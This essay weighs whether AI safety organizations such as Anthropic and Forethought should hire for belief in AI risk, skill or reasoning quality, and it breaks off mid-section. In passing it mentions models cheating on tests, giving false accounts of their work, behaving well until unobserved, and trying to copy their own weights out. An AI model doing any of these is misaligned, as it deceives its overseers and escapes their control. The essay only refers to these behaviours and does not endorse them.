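Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to prospectus figures in Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), so at least 82 percent of its staff had joined in the previous 21 months. Nolan found that most early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

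Amodei has apparently worried about this too. In the summer of 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Mills that Amodei had doubts about newer employees. This account is secondhand, and it is somewhat at odds with the faith in everyone's motives that he had expressed in February. Perhaps he changed his mind as the stock listing approached and the pay grew more tempting, or perhaps he speaks more positively about his staff in public than in private.

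In November 2026, Amodei discussed hiring in a broadcast conversation with Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive. He said he spent 40 to 50 percent of his time on talent and culture, up from his February estimate of a third to 40 percent. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reveals four types of people* (2026) reported that he also described kinds of people Anthropic avoids even if they are highly skilled. According to Gazete Oksijen, he wants people who have small egos, work well in teams and care about the public good.

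Most of this would suit a hospital or a law firm. Only the concern for the public good has much to do with a mission, and someone who thought catastrophe unlikely could share that concern. Amodei also had good reason to describe a harmonious workforce. AFP's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026) notes that he was speaking to investors at an event hosted by one of the banks selling Anthropic's shares.

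Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI before leaving in 2024, thinks the company should do more to select hires for commitment to its mission.

A modest fall in the share of committed staff could do disproportionate harm. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, modeled firms of two workers, each either motivated or selfish, that produce something only if both make an effort. If 90 percent of workers are motivated and they pair up at random, 81 percent of pairs consist of two motivated people. If only 60 percent are motivated, that falls to 36 percent. Pay can get selfish people to work, so these figures exaggerate the problem wherever the employer can measure effort. They may be more accurate for a safety review in which one inattentive person can let a serious fault through.

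Screening slows dilution but doesn't stop it. Suppose that 90 percent of Anthropic's 940 employees were committed at the end of 2024, that all of them stayed, and that only half of later applicants were committed. Without screening, about 57 percent of the later workforce of 5,300 would be committed. If the company had used an interview that passed 70 percent of committed applicants and 30 percent of the rest, the share would be about 74 percent. That is a large improvement, but the uncommitted share would still have risen from one in ten to about one in four. A company worried about dilution could also grow more slowly.

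Recruits may also be the wrong people to worry about. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training its AI beyond a certain capability level unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. The company blamed competition and a lack of regulation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. That decision fell to its leaders, not its newest salespeople. In *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, Landymore (2026) mocks Amodei for doubting his employees' motives while preparing to list the company on the stock market, even though he had left OpenAI partly because he found it too commercial. The tone is unfair, but a culture interview doesn't screen founders or shareholders.

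In their 2005 paper, Besley and Ghatak warn that matching workers to a mission makes an organization more conservative and harder to change. They treat this mostly as a drawback, but a safety advocate might welcome it, since staff who joined because of a pledge should make it harder to drop. Yet Anthropic has interviewed candidates about culture since it began, and it still dropped its pledge. Its employees may have opposed the change and lost, or they may have agreed that keeping the promise would only help less careful rivals.

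### What engineers take with them

Engineers at a leading AI company learn things that nobody publishes, such as which training methods fail and how to keep thousands of chips running together for months. An engineer who thinks the danger from AI is imaginary has little reason to refuse if a careless competitor offers to double her pay, and she would take that knowledge with her. A safety-minded company that hires her could therefore end up speeding up the competitor's AI development.

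Anthropic's history complicates this argument. Its seven founders left OpenAI largely over safety and then built one of the strongest AI developers in the world. If they had cared less about safety, they might have stayed at OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anyone who agrees with those researchers has at least as much reason to worry about what believers in AI risk build after they leave as about engineers who leave for money.

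An engineer whom Anthropic turns down can probably get a job at a competitor the same month. Rejecting her slows that competitor only if the knowledge she would later have brought from Anthropic is worth more to it than the extra years of work it now gets from her. That could be true of a bright graduate who would otherwise have gone into banking, but it is much less likely for an experienced researcher with three offers from AI companies.

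Hiring people who care about safety may also improve other companies, if Amodei is right. According to Fore, when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says that after a competitor has heard this five times, it gets sick of it and sets up a team to do the same thing. Recruits who came for the stock would only give the competitor a reason to pay more. But Amodei is describing his own recruiting method, and a company that had lost five engineers to Anthropic would have had other reasons to copy Anthropic.

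## The case for hiring on skill and leaving belief aside

Most employers don't mind hiring people who want the job for the money. In a discussion of *Some notes on common challenges building EA orgs* (Kuhn, 2022), one commenter said that Coca-Cola finds people who have done similar jobs elsewhere and pays them, rather than looking for people with a deep love of sugary drinks. The commenter was explaining why so many idealistic nonprofits had young staff and first-time managers.

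The same reasoning can apply to AI safety. A safety measure is no weaker because the person who built it finds talk of extinction silly. If an employer can inspect a candidate's work, it doesn't need to guess at their beliefs, and a wrong guess could lead it to reject someone good at the job.

### Three jobs in the hands of a doubter

An engineer who guards a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of it, may think the chance of an AI catastrophe is negligible. She would still restrict access to the files and log every attempt to copy them, because a theft could cost her employer billions. But she might spend a month preparing for foreign spies when a believer would prepare for the model itself to try to send its weights to an outside computer. Her manager can correct for this by giving her a list of threats, and the company can then pay outsiders to attack the system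 and see whether they get in.

Belief matters more for someone who tests models for dangerous abilities. If she runs a fixed set of tests, her opinions can affect only how hard she tries, and spot checks would help with that. If she designs the tests, her opinions can also affect what she investigates. When a model gives a false account of what it did, a doubter may record an ordinary error and move on, while a believer may spend a week looking for deception. Either could be wrong. But if the doubter reports a danger, outsiders will find her harder to dismiss than the believer.

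An accountant at a safety nonprofit calculates payroll tax the same way whatever he believes about AI risk. His beliefs could affect how fast he thinks the organization should spend its savings, since someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years has little reason to save money for ten years from now. But the board makes that decision, and he can draw up a budget for fast or slow spending whichever he prefers.

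In AI safety jobs, doubt about AI risk affects which problems a person works on much more than how well they solve them. An employer that sets the priorities itself can therefore hire doubters at little risk, but this argument weakens as employees get more choice over what to work on.

### The dispute over aligned hires

Many AI safety nonprofits grew out of effective altruism, and people in that movement have argued for years on its online forum about whether new staff must be "aligned". People use the word loosely, and *What actually is “value-alignment”?* argues that they typically mean commitment to a whole set of views, not just to the goal of doing the most good.

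In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024), Zachary Robinson concludes that effective altruism's organizations often underrate experience relative to intelligence and alignment. He argues that accounting has established methods that take years to learn, and that a brilliant, devoted generalist can't work them out from first principles. In January 2023, Robinson became head of the American arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed about a dozen of the movement's projects. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed two months earlier. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors and was later convicted of fraud. In mid-2022, Effective Ventures had only one in-house lawyer, who had just started.

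Nesic Skuratova (2024), in *Hiring non-EA Talent*, suggests deciding how much alignment each job needs. Some jobs may need nine out of ten, but three may be enough for others, such as handling taxes, which doesn't depend on the organization's mission. A commenter replied that employers often measure the wrong thing. A person can care deeply about one organization's mission for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, and a test of loyalty to the movement also picks up culture, social class and thinking style.

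Kuhn argues that as organizations get bigger, people start to do things that help themselves and harm the organization, such as fudging numbers or asking for staff they don't need. Kuhn considers hiring people who share the mission one of the best checks on this. But the payments company Wave, where Kuhn worked, mostly hired people who cared about its own mission and didn't belong to the movement. Bankman-Fried's case also suggests that employers shouldn't take professed commitment as evidence of honesty.

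One commenter on Nesic Skuratova's essay warned that outsiders would slowly pull an organization toward mainstream views, and that the change might be hard to notice from year to year. Another asked why a talented outsider would accept low pay at an obscure nonprofit, and suspected it was often for lack of better offers. This second worry hardly applies to Anthropic, which pays very high salaries.

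At least two people in the movement have checked whether outside experts do better than insiders, and both got mixed results. One of them, Ben, wanted Effective Ventures to hire more outside experts and, to support the case, listed all the major problems there that he or she knew of and noted whether experts from outside the movement had helped. Ben reported in the thread *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”* that the outsiders did better than insiders in some cases and worse in about as many. Ben's list isn't public. Another commenter pointed out that experts who arrive after insiders have created a problem start at a disadvantage, so the tally may underrate experts who are hired from the start.

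AK. and West (2022), in *Does participation in Effective Altruism predict success when applying to CEA?*, analyzed 492 applications for eight jobs at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The application form asked about eleven kinds of involvement in the movement, such as leading a local group or donating to effective charities. Each additional kind multiplied an applicant's odds of getting through the trial task by 1.17, which would raise a 20 percent chance to about 23 percent. AK. and West advise hiring managers not to filter strongly on involvement.

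This is useful evidence for the skill-first view, because few employers have more reason to want members of the movement. But the analysis only covers who got through the hiring process, not who did the job well. If the hiring managers read the answers about involvement, some of the small effect may reflect the managers' own preferences.

The evidence doesn't favor hiring on résumés either. The Centre also studied 85 applicants for one engineering job, in *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's full-stack engineer*. Traditional qualifications had almost no correlation with getting an offer, and candidates with long experience at prestigious employers often failed. An employer that stops asking about belief still has to find out whether candidates can do the work.

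### Context and alignment

Experienced professionals rejected for safety jobs often can't tell whether the employer doubted their skill, their knowledge of the field or their convictions. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025) describes a highly skilled applicant for chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, who was rejected in the first round and didn't understand why. The applicant told gergo "Oh, I get it now" after attending one of the movement's conferences.

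According to gergo, the applicant lacked context. Gergo uses the word to mean knowing which organizations exist in the field and how they hope to reduce the danger, what terms like "takeoff" mean, and which books and people have been influential. A newcomer can learn much of this quickly, and can understand an idea without accepting it.

In the discussion of *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), the commenter DW11 most clearly distinguished context, the knowledge a particular job requires, from alignment, which means "actually believing". DW11 had plenty of context in a job outside AI, knowing the product, the reasons for building it and everyone involved, but didn't think the product was very good and would probably leave for a better offer.

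The distinction helps the case for hiring on skill, because an employer can require context without requiring belief. An employer can ask an applicant to explain why some researchers expect AI systems to deceive their trainers, and judge the explanation without asking whether she agrees. In practice, employers mix the two. For example, gergo imagines hiring managers asking themselves how much they would have to argue with a candidate who just doesn't "get" some things. That description could fit a candidate who has never heard the argument or one who has studied it and found a flaw.

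David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, told gergo that he had made an effort to recruit outsiders and didn't care whether they knew the field's jargon or its people. But it was very important to him that they take AI risk seriously and expect advanced AI fairly soon.

Applicants can spend months proving both their skill and their belief. Marais, a freelance web designer, treated paid work as a side project for half a year while taking courses, redesigning one safety organization's website and part of another's for free, and attending a conference, but still had no confirmed paid contract in the field. The usual advice was to write publicly about AI safety, but Marais thought this was a poor use of time for someone like an operations specialist. Ben West, who coauthored the Centre's analysis and was trying to hire such people, agreed. He thought applicants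 should show success at the job they wanted, which usually doesn't involve writing.

Karen Maria Alston, who was also trying to enter the field, wondered whether the system selects people who can withstand a long period of uncertainty instead of those who could contribute most. DW11 asked what all the proof was for. A web designer or human resources manager is unlikely to leave to make AI more powerful.

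Some rejected applicants suspect other motives. Geoffrey Miller told gergo that young staff are often biased against older applicants, and that showing alignment also means signaling left-leaning politics and atheism. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, replied that he had found people receptive to his ideas. These accounts come from people who chose to write in, and rejected applicants seldom get feedback, so the accounts are better evidence that the process confuses people than of why it turns them away. An experienced professional makes the opposite complaint in *Does EA recruitment overly focus on skills to the detriment…*, arguing that employers test skills too much and attitudes too late, although attitudes are harder to teach.

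### Whether belief follows the work

If people come to share an employer's concerns after they join, testing their beliefs before hiring them is premature. Most outsiders have never encountered effective altruism's best arguments, rather than having rejected it, according to a commenter on *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals*. Something similar may be true of AI risk, since an engineer who spends a year watching models cheat on tests sees evidence she would never have seen at a bank.

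There are few recorded cases. Nesic Skuratova describes how the effective altruism group in Serbia hired two part-time employees who had experience in the charity world but no connection to the movement. They took an introductory course in their first month, and one later began to spread the ideas among professional contacts. A conference in Utrecht hired a professional event manager who had never heard of the movement, and a colleague called the new hire "amazing". However, these people were new to the movement rather than skeptical of it, and neither case involved AI risk.

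The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is a closer match. For more than a decade, he had known people who feared an AI catastrophe, but he had not joined their efforts. In 2022 he took leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI, where he devised a way to mark AI-written text invisibly so that a detector could recognize it. That year he wrote that AI might be one of several dangers to civilization, but that he worried about malicious people using it long before machines pursued aims of their own. His method could help against plagiarism and propaganda whether or not he was right about these risks.

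Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked together at Princeton, are more thorough skeptics. They argue that AI is a normal technology and that policy shouldn't center on superintelligence. They have also shown how popular tests of AI agents can mislead, which is useful to anyone who relies on these tests to detect danger.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, changed their minds and became publicly alarmed in 2023, citing the speed of recent progress. But they had worked on AI for decades without becoming alarmed, which suggests that new evidence matters more than a new workplace. No one knows how often doubters change their minds after joining a safety team, partly because teams that reject doubters can't see whether they would have.

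### Where skill includes a view of the risk

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted organizations by whether a manager can observe the work and its results. As *Challenges in Scaling EA Organizations* explains, managers at an agency that mails pension checks can observe both. Commanders of a peacetime army can see that their soldiers train but not whether they would win a war. In what Wilson called coping organizations, both the tasks and the results are unclear.

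Payroll work at a safety nonprofit is easy to judge, because a manager can check whether people were paid correctly. Testing AI models is harder to judge, because a team can show that it ran every test but not that it would notice a dangerous model. Choosing research directions and making grants are harder still, because nobody may know for ten years whether a choice was good.

A grantmaker's view of the risk can determine what she funds. Suppose she can fund either a program that is certain to prevent some ordinary harm or research that would remove one-thousandth of the risk of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would be 100,000 times as bad as the ordinary harm and its probability is p, the research is worth 100,000 × 0.001 × p, or 100p, times as much as the program. The research is therefore worth 20 times as much as the program if p is 20 percent, but only half as much if p is half a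 percent.

The two grants are equal if the risk is 1 percent, so a skeptic who puts it at 2 percent makes the same choice as someone who puts it at 20. The employer could also tell a complete doubter to assume 10 percent, much as an insurer gives its staff a standard mortality table. But it can't give her the one-thousandth figure, which depends on how she thinks a catastrophe would happen and which research would prevent it. Someone who finds every route to catastrophe far-fetched may struggle to say which is most plausible.

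An employer that requires applicants to believe in AI risk is grading them against its own answer to a disputed question. It may be entitled to do so, since donors gave it money to act on that answer, but then it isn't hiring on skill alone. Advocates of the requirement could say that the belief is part of the skill, and that a grantmaker who denies the danger is like a doctor who denies germs. That would be a good answer if the danger were as well established as germs are, but it isn't.

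The two sides agree about more jobs than their slogans suggest.

| Work | What the writer would look for | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Professional training | Robinson |
| Payroll, office management | Competence; neutrality about the movement is often fine | Nesic Skuratova |
| Information security, operations, hands-on experiments | Skill, with less need for context | gergo |
| In-house law | Broad legal skill and enough alignment to weigh legal risk against the mission | Robinson |
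| Strategy, theoretical research, management | Much more context, plus close alignment in many senior jobs | gergo |
| Choosing which causes to fund | Shared values, such as impartiality | Robinson |

The commenter who warned about drift toward the mainstream conceded that professional skill matters more in jobs like accounting. But Robinson, who wants more weight on experience, had to stay on as chief executive after a long search found nobody who knew enough about both the movement and operations. Tom Rowlands of Open Philanthropy, speaking for himself, told gergo that a financier who wants to make AI safety grants may need to know the strengths and weaknesses of rival strategies, which can take much longer to learn than the basic concepts. A well-read person who doubts AI risk could still have that knowledge.

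People don't always stay in the job they were hired for. A nonprofit may hire an operations manager for her skill, and three years later she may apply to run its grants program. If the nonprofit then prefers a less qualified colleague because he is more aligned with its mission, it risks the internal conflict that the same commenter predicted. It could avoid some of the resentment by telling her before she joins that some roles may be closed to her, but some good candidates would then turn the job down.

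## The case for selecting good reasoning whatever its conclusions

An employer that is unsure about AI risk can still judge how well applicants reason about it. It could ask all applicants to estimate the risk and give their reasons, then score only the reasons. Applicants would pass or fail on how carefully they reasoned, whether or not they believed in the risk.

Selecting for good reasoning whatever its conclusions only makes sense if careful people reach different conclusions about AI, and they seem to. In forum discussions involving the philosopher Will MacAskill, one comment describes most researchers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute as "pretty sceptical" of existential risk from AI. Another is a question about why their estimates differed so much from those of careful safety researchers such as Paul Christiano.

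Estimates also go out of date. Suppose a company hires a researcher because he thinks one kind of AI failure is very likely, and three years later new training methods make it rare. If he got his opinion from his friends, he will probably keep it for as long as they do, while a colleague who based hers on the evidence is more likely to notice the change and suggest that the team work on something else.

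### Whether Forethought should hire a skeptic

Forethought is a research group that studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. It had nine staff, six of them researchers, when it advertised for more. Lizka, one of the researchers, wrote in *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe* that the team's range of worldviews was too narrow. Lizka wanted colleagues who were open to weird ideas but skeptical, and who would try unfamiliar ways of thinking and drop them if they didn't help.

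One commenter mostly agreed but made an exception for "normal technology" skeptics like Narayanan and Kapoor. The commenter thought working with anyone whose starting assumptions were that different would be "pretty frustrating and unproductive", though a visit of a week or so might be great. The commenter wanted colleagues to at least agree that superintelligent AI is possible and likely this century.

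Lizka replied that a strong belief that AI won't change the world much was one of the few things "fully out of scope" for Forethought, because projects built on it would make little sense there. But someone who thought this conclusion was probably right could still fit in, Lizka added, by treating the work as a bet that they were wrong. Another commenter rejected even this limit, saying that a person who expected little from AI could work on the governance of outer space, or write up the case against rapid change and answer the objections. Someone else in the thread had a shortlist of exciting candidates that included a person who didn't believe at all that AI would cause explosive growth.

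The participants weren't always discussing the same view. One of them pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor say AI's effects depend on how people deploy it, which gives society many chances to intervene. They don't say AI will change little. Lizka had admitted to not really remembering their position. An employer that rules out a school of thought should first check what its members think.

Lizka's idea of a bet is sound, since an astronomer can search for life on other planets while thinking there probably isn't any. The bet works less well if someone who doubts AI risk has to argue about first principles every week. One such colleague could take up much of everyone's time in a team of six, but would have little effect on a company of thousands.

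Forethought tells applicants on its recruiting page that it takes seriously unusual ideas such as an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Forethought is asking applicants for something between belief and indifference, since a person can take an idea seriously for a year and then reject it.

### Measuring open-mindedness

Psychologists measure part of what Lizka wanted with a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against a favored belief, spending enough time on a problem, and weighing other people's opinions. The version in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)* has 11 statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). For statements that count in reverse, the scorer subtracts the rating from 6. Here is how one applicant might score on four of the statements.

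| Statement | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong. | 4 | 4 |
| Changing your mind is a sign of weakness. (reversed) | 1 | 5 |
| It is OK to ignore evidence against your established beliefs. (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
| There is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues. | 3 | 3 |

The applicant averages 4 out of 5. Most applicants could tell which answers an employer wanted. The scale also measures how people believe they should think and is, according to its own description, "not a measure of thinking itself".

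Even so, the scores have predictive value when people have no reason to fake them. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that the scores strongly predict how well people solve reasoning problems and avoid superstition and conspiracy theories. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, ran three online studies to find out why high scorers might make better judgments.

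In the first study, 183 people saw dozens of objects on a screen for four seconds and could look again as often as they liked. They then guessed which type was most common and gave a range for the total. High scorers looked more often and did better. The correlation was about 0.18 for the guesses and 0.28 for the ranges, which is useful but leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. In the second study, the researchers fixed the number of looks for 220 people, and high scorers no longer did better.

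In the third study, 200 people predicted the results of ten football games, with up to ten facts available about each. High scorers again gathered more facts, and they did better on the six games that the favorite won. In the four upsets, people who had gathered more facts did worse because the facts favored the losing team.

These results suggest that open-minded people do better mainly because they keep looking for evidence. An interviewer who gives every applicant the same page of facts may therefore fail to notice who is open-minded. Searching longer helps only if the evidence is sound, so an applicant who reads twenty essays by people who agree with each other may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

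### Forecasts and the Brier score

Forecasting tournaments test judgments closer to those that safety researchers make. Starting in 2011, a US intelligence research agency had five university teams compete to predict world events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 forecasters from the Good Judgment team, which beat the others two years in a row. These forecasters made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and they took about two hours of tests before they began forecasting, so their forecasting results couldn't influence their test answers.

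The best forecasters were more open-minded, but they were also better at inductive reasoning and knew more about politics. Their behavior during the tournament mattered too, especially how often they updated their forecasts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock, one of the team's leaders, and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that commitment to updating and self-improvement was roughly three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence, the next-strongest predictor. An employer would probably learn more from an applicant's record of changed forecasts than from a questionnaire about changing one's mind.

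Employers can teach some reasoning skills. Mellers et al. (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to training in probabilistic reasoning and to teams, and both made forecasts more accurate. That weakens the case for rejecting an able applicant who reasons carelessly about probabilities.

The tournament used the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a forecaster gave each outcome and what happened, counting the outcome that occurred as 1 and the other as 0. If a forecaster gives an event a 75 percent chance and it happens, her score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If it doesn't happen, her score is (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125.

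The score rewards honesty. If she believes the chance is 75 percent and says so, her expected score is 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375. If she claims to be certain, it is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is worse because lower scores are better.

Calibration is a narrower quality. A calibrated person's 70 percent predictions come true about 70 percent of the time. Most people fall short of this. In the first study by Haran and colleagues, participants were asked for ranges they were 80 percent sure contained the right number, but only 52 percent of the ranges did. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because someone who answers "50 percent" to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

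An employer can't use either measure to find out whose estimate of catastrophic AI risk is right. Suppose a doubter puts the risk over the next thirty years at 1 percent and a believer puts it at 30 percent. If no catastrophe happens, the doubter gets the better Brier score, 0.0002 against 0.18, even though the believer may have been right about the odds. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts. An employer could instead ask applicants to forecast events in the next few months, such as whether a new model will reach a certain test score, but it would have to wait for the results or find applicants who already keep a record of their forecasts.

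### Stating the other side's case

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to pass for a believer in a view they reject. He named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The blogger Leah Libresco soon ran an ideological Turing test in which atheists and Christians answered questions both as themselves and as each other, and readers guessed who was sincere.

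To use this test in hiring, an employer could ask an applicant who worries about AI to write a page as a skeptic, and a skeptic to write one as someone who worries. Judges who hold the view in question would then read these pages mixed with sincere ones and decide which are genuine. If the judges accept 70 percent of the sincere pages, an applicant passes by convincing about 70 percent of the judges. An applicant who writes that skeptics "just don't care about the future" will convince hardly any of them.

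Applicants can't pass the test by claiming to be open-minded. But it measures knowledge and mimicry as well as fairness, and an outsider who has never met a safety researcher would struggle however well she reasoned. Applicants would also have to write under supervision, since a chatbot can produce either page in seconds.

### One question, four answers

Employers can draw on all these measures in interviews. For example, an employer could ask every applicant, "How likely is it that AI causes a catastrophe in the next thirty years, and what would change your mind?"

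A careful believer might answer, "I'd say about 15 percent. I think there's a 60 percent chance that AI becomes far more capable than people, a 50 percent chance that it then has bad aims that tests miss, and a 50 percent chance that, if so, we fail to stop it. Models already cheat on tests in ways their trainers didn't expect. If developers could reliably predict how a new model would misbehave, I'd halve my estimate for bad aims that tests miss."

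A careful doubter might say, "My estimate is about 0.6 percent. I'd also put 60 percent on the first step, but only 10 percent on each of the others. Big experiments take months and the easy discoveries run out, so I think people will have time to find faults and fix them. The best argument against me is that a capable system might behave well until it no longer had to. If one did that through a year of testing, I'd raise the second number to 50 percent, which would bring my estimate to 3 percent."

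The careless believer says, "It's at least 50 percent. Models already cheat on tests, and everyone serious is terrified. People who disagree are paid to. Nothing would change my mind." The careless doubter says, "It's zero. The risk is hype. People predicted disaster from trains, too, and we're still here. I'd change my mind if robots took over."

The guide gives one point for each of the following:

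1. The applicant shows how they arrived at the estimate.
2. They support it with a relevant fact, not just with who agrees.
3. They state a serious objection in terms its supporters would accept.
4. They name something that people could observe before a catastrophe, and say how it would change the estimate.

| Answer | Steps | Fact | Objection | Change of mind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful believer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
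| Careful doubter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Careless believer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Careless doubter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the passing mark is 3, both careful applicants pass. The believer might have earned the missing point if the interviewer had asked her for the best objection, so a fair interviewer would ask every applicant for one.

Real doubters can meet this standard. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a point similar to the careful doubter's about discoveries. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper against the intelligence explosion, growth rates from computing's early years mislead because they predate bottlenecks and the loss of easy gains. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. An interviewer could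 now ask him whether one does.

The guide is lenient about facts. The comparison with trains earns the same point as the doubter's argument about experiments, although the comparison is much weaker. A stricter guide would have scorers judge how well each fact supports the estimate, but that would give them more room to reward their own opinions.

### When agreement passes for good reasoning

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. The psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard demonstrated it in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983). They asked students whether conclusions followed logically from premises. One argument went from "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" to "some addictive things are not cigarettes". The conclusion doesn't follow, but the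 argument can seem valid because the conclusion is true. The table shows how often the students accepted each kind of argument.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

The students accepted bad arguments for believable conclusions more often than good arguments for unbelievable ones. If an interviewer who feared AI catastrophe made errors at the same rates, he would pass 71 percent of careless believers but only 56 percent of careful doubters. Interviews differ from logic puzzles, and an interviewer with a scoring guide and follow-up questions could do better. But expertise doesn't remove the problem. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper with the same methods but different results, and they rated the methods lower when the results contradicted their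 views.

An employer could check its interviewers in a similar way. It could write pairs of answers with equally good reasoning and opposite conclusions about AI risk, and give each scorer one answer from each pair. If the answers expressing belief in the risk scored higher on average, the scorers would be rewarding the conclusion. Hiding the applicant's estimate of the risk wouldn't be enough to prevent this, since the applicant's reasons usually reveal it.

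Choosing open-minded interviewers may not solve the problem either. Earlier research that Haran and colleagues cite found less belief bias among people who score high on the open-mindedness scale. But Stanovich and Toplak discuss the paradox that the scale does little to predict myside bias, the habit of favoring arguments for one's own convictions. Many people who work in AI safety hold this kind of conviction about the danger from AI.

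Vocabulary can also make a doubter look muddled. Lizka suspects that the usual way of talking about "alignment" or "an AI" contains assumptions. An applicant who rejects them may have to spend much of her answer explaining why the question is badly framed, while a believer can answer in familiar terms and sound clear.

The questionnaire also has a wording problem, because a religious applicant may read a statement about revising "beliefs" as a question about faith, and score low without being any less careful about evidence at work. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, asked about "beliefs" in one study and "opinions" in two others. An employer that used the scale would need to choose its wording carefully. Applicants could still fake their answers, and they can rehearse displays of reasoning too. Pelaez (2026), in *Anthropic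 Culture Interview (questions and prep)*, already tells candidates to show "a healthy degree of skepticism".

### Good reasoning without commitment

A statistician who only wants an interesting problem and a market salary could score 4 on the guide. She might also be the first to decide against repeating a dull safety test when nobody will check. This is what worries people who want to hire for commitment, and a test of reasoning does not address it.

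Good reasoners may also decide that the mission is wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, employed people with very different expectations about the speed of AI progress. In its *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett tells his colleague Ege Erdil that Erdil expects slower progress than anyone else there, and that he, Barnett, may expect the fastest. In 2025 they left with another colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. This dismayed people who feared rapid AI progress.

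All three had studied AI's future for a living and would probably have passed a test of reasoning. Asking how soon they expected powerful AI wouldn't have helped, because Barnett and Erdil disagreed about that and still founded the same company. To avoid training its future opponents, an employer would have had to ask the three what they hoped AI would do.

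## Does fit with an organization predict performance and retention?

Finding out what applicants hope AI will do helps an employer only if people who share the employer's hopes make better employees. Psychologists have studied the broader question for decades by comparing person-organization fit, the degree to which a person's values match the organization's, with job performance and retention. On average, employees who fit are happier in their jobs and somewhat less likely to leave, but they perform only slightly better.

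Most of this research took place in ordinary workplaces such as accounting firms, warehouses and call centers. The researchers asked about values such as adaptability and tolerance, not about risks to human survival, so their results are only indirect evidence about mission screening.

### Three ways to measure fit

*Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) separates three measures of fit that often give different results. To measure perceived fit, researchers ask people how well they fit. A common questionnaire, quoted in QIC-WD's research summary for employers, *Employee Fit*, includes the statement "My personal values match my organization's values and culture." To measure subjective fit, researchers ask each person to describe their own values and the organization's, then calculate how similar the two descriptions are. They calculate objective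 fit the same way, but someone else describes the organization.

Suppose an engineer ranks five values by how much they matter to her, then by how much she thinks they matter to her company. Her colleagues also rank the values by how much they think each matters to the company.

| Value | Her own ranking | Her ranking for the company | Colleagues' ranking for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 1 | 2 | 3 |
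| Honesty | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Teamwork | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Speed | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Profit | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Fit can be calculated by correlating the rankings. Her own ranking correlates 0.80 with her ranking for the company, but only 0.20 with her colleagues' ranking. She has high subjective fit and low objective fit, because she thinks the company is more cautious than her colleagues think it is. If a researcher asked her whether she fits in, she would probably say yes.

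A culture interview is most like a measure of perceived fit, because the interviewer forms an overall impression rather than calculating fit. But the interviewer has known the applicant for only an hour.

### What interviewers respond to

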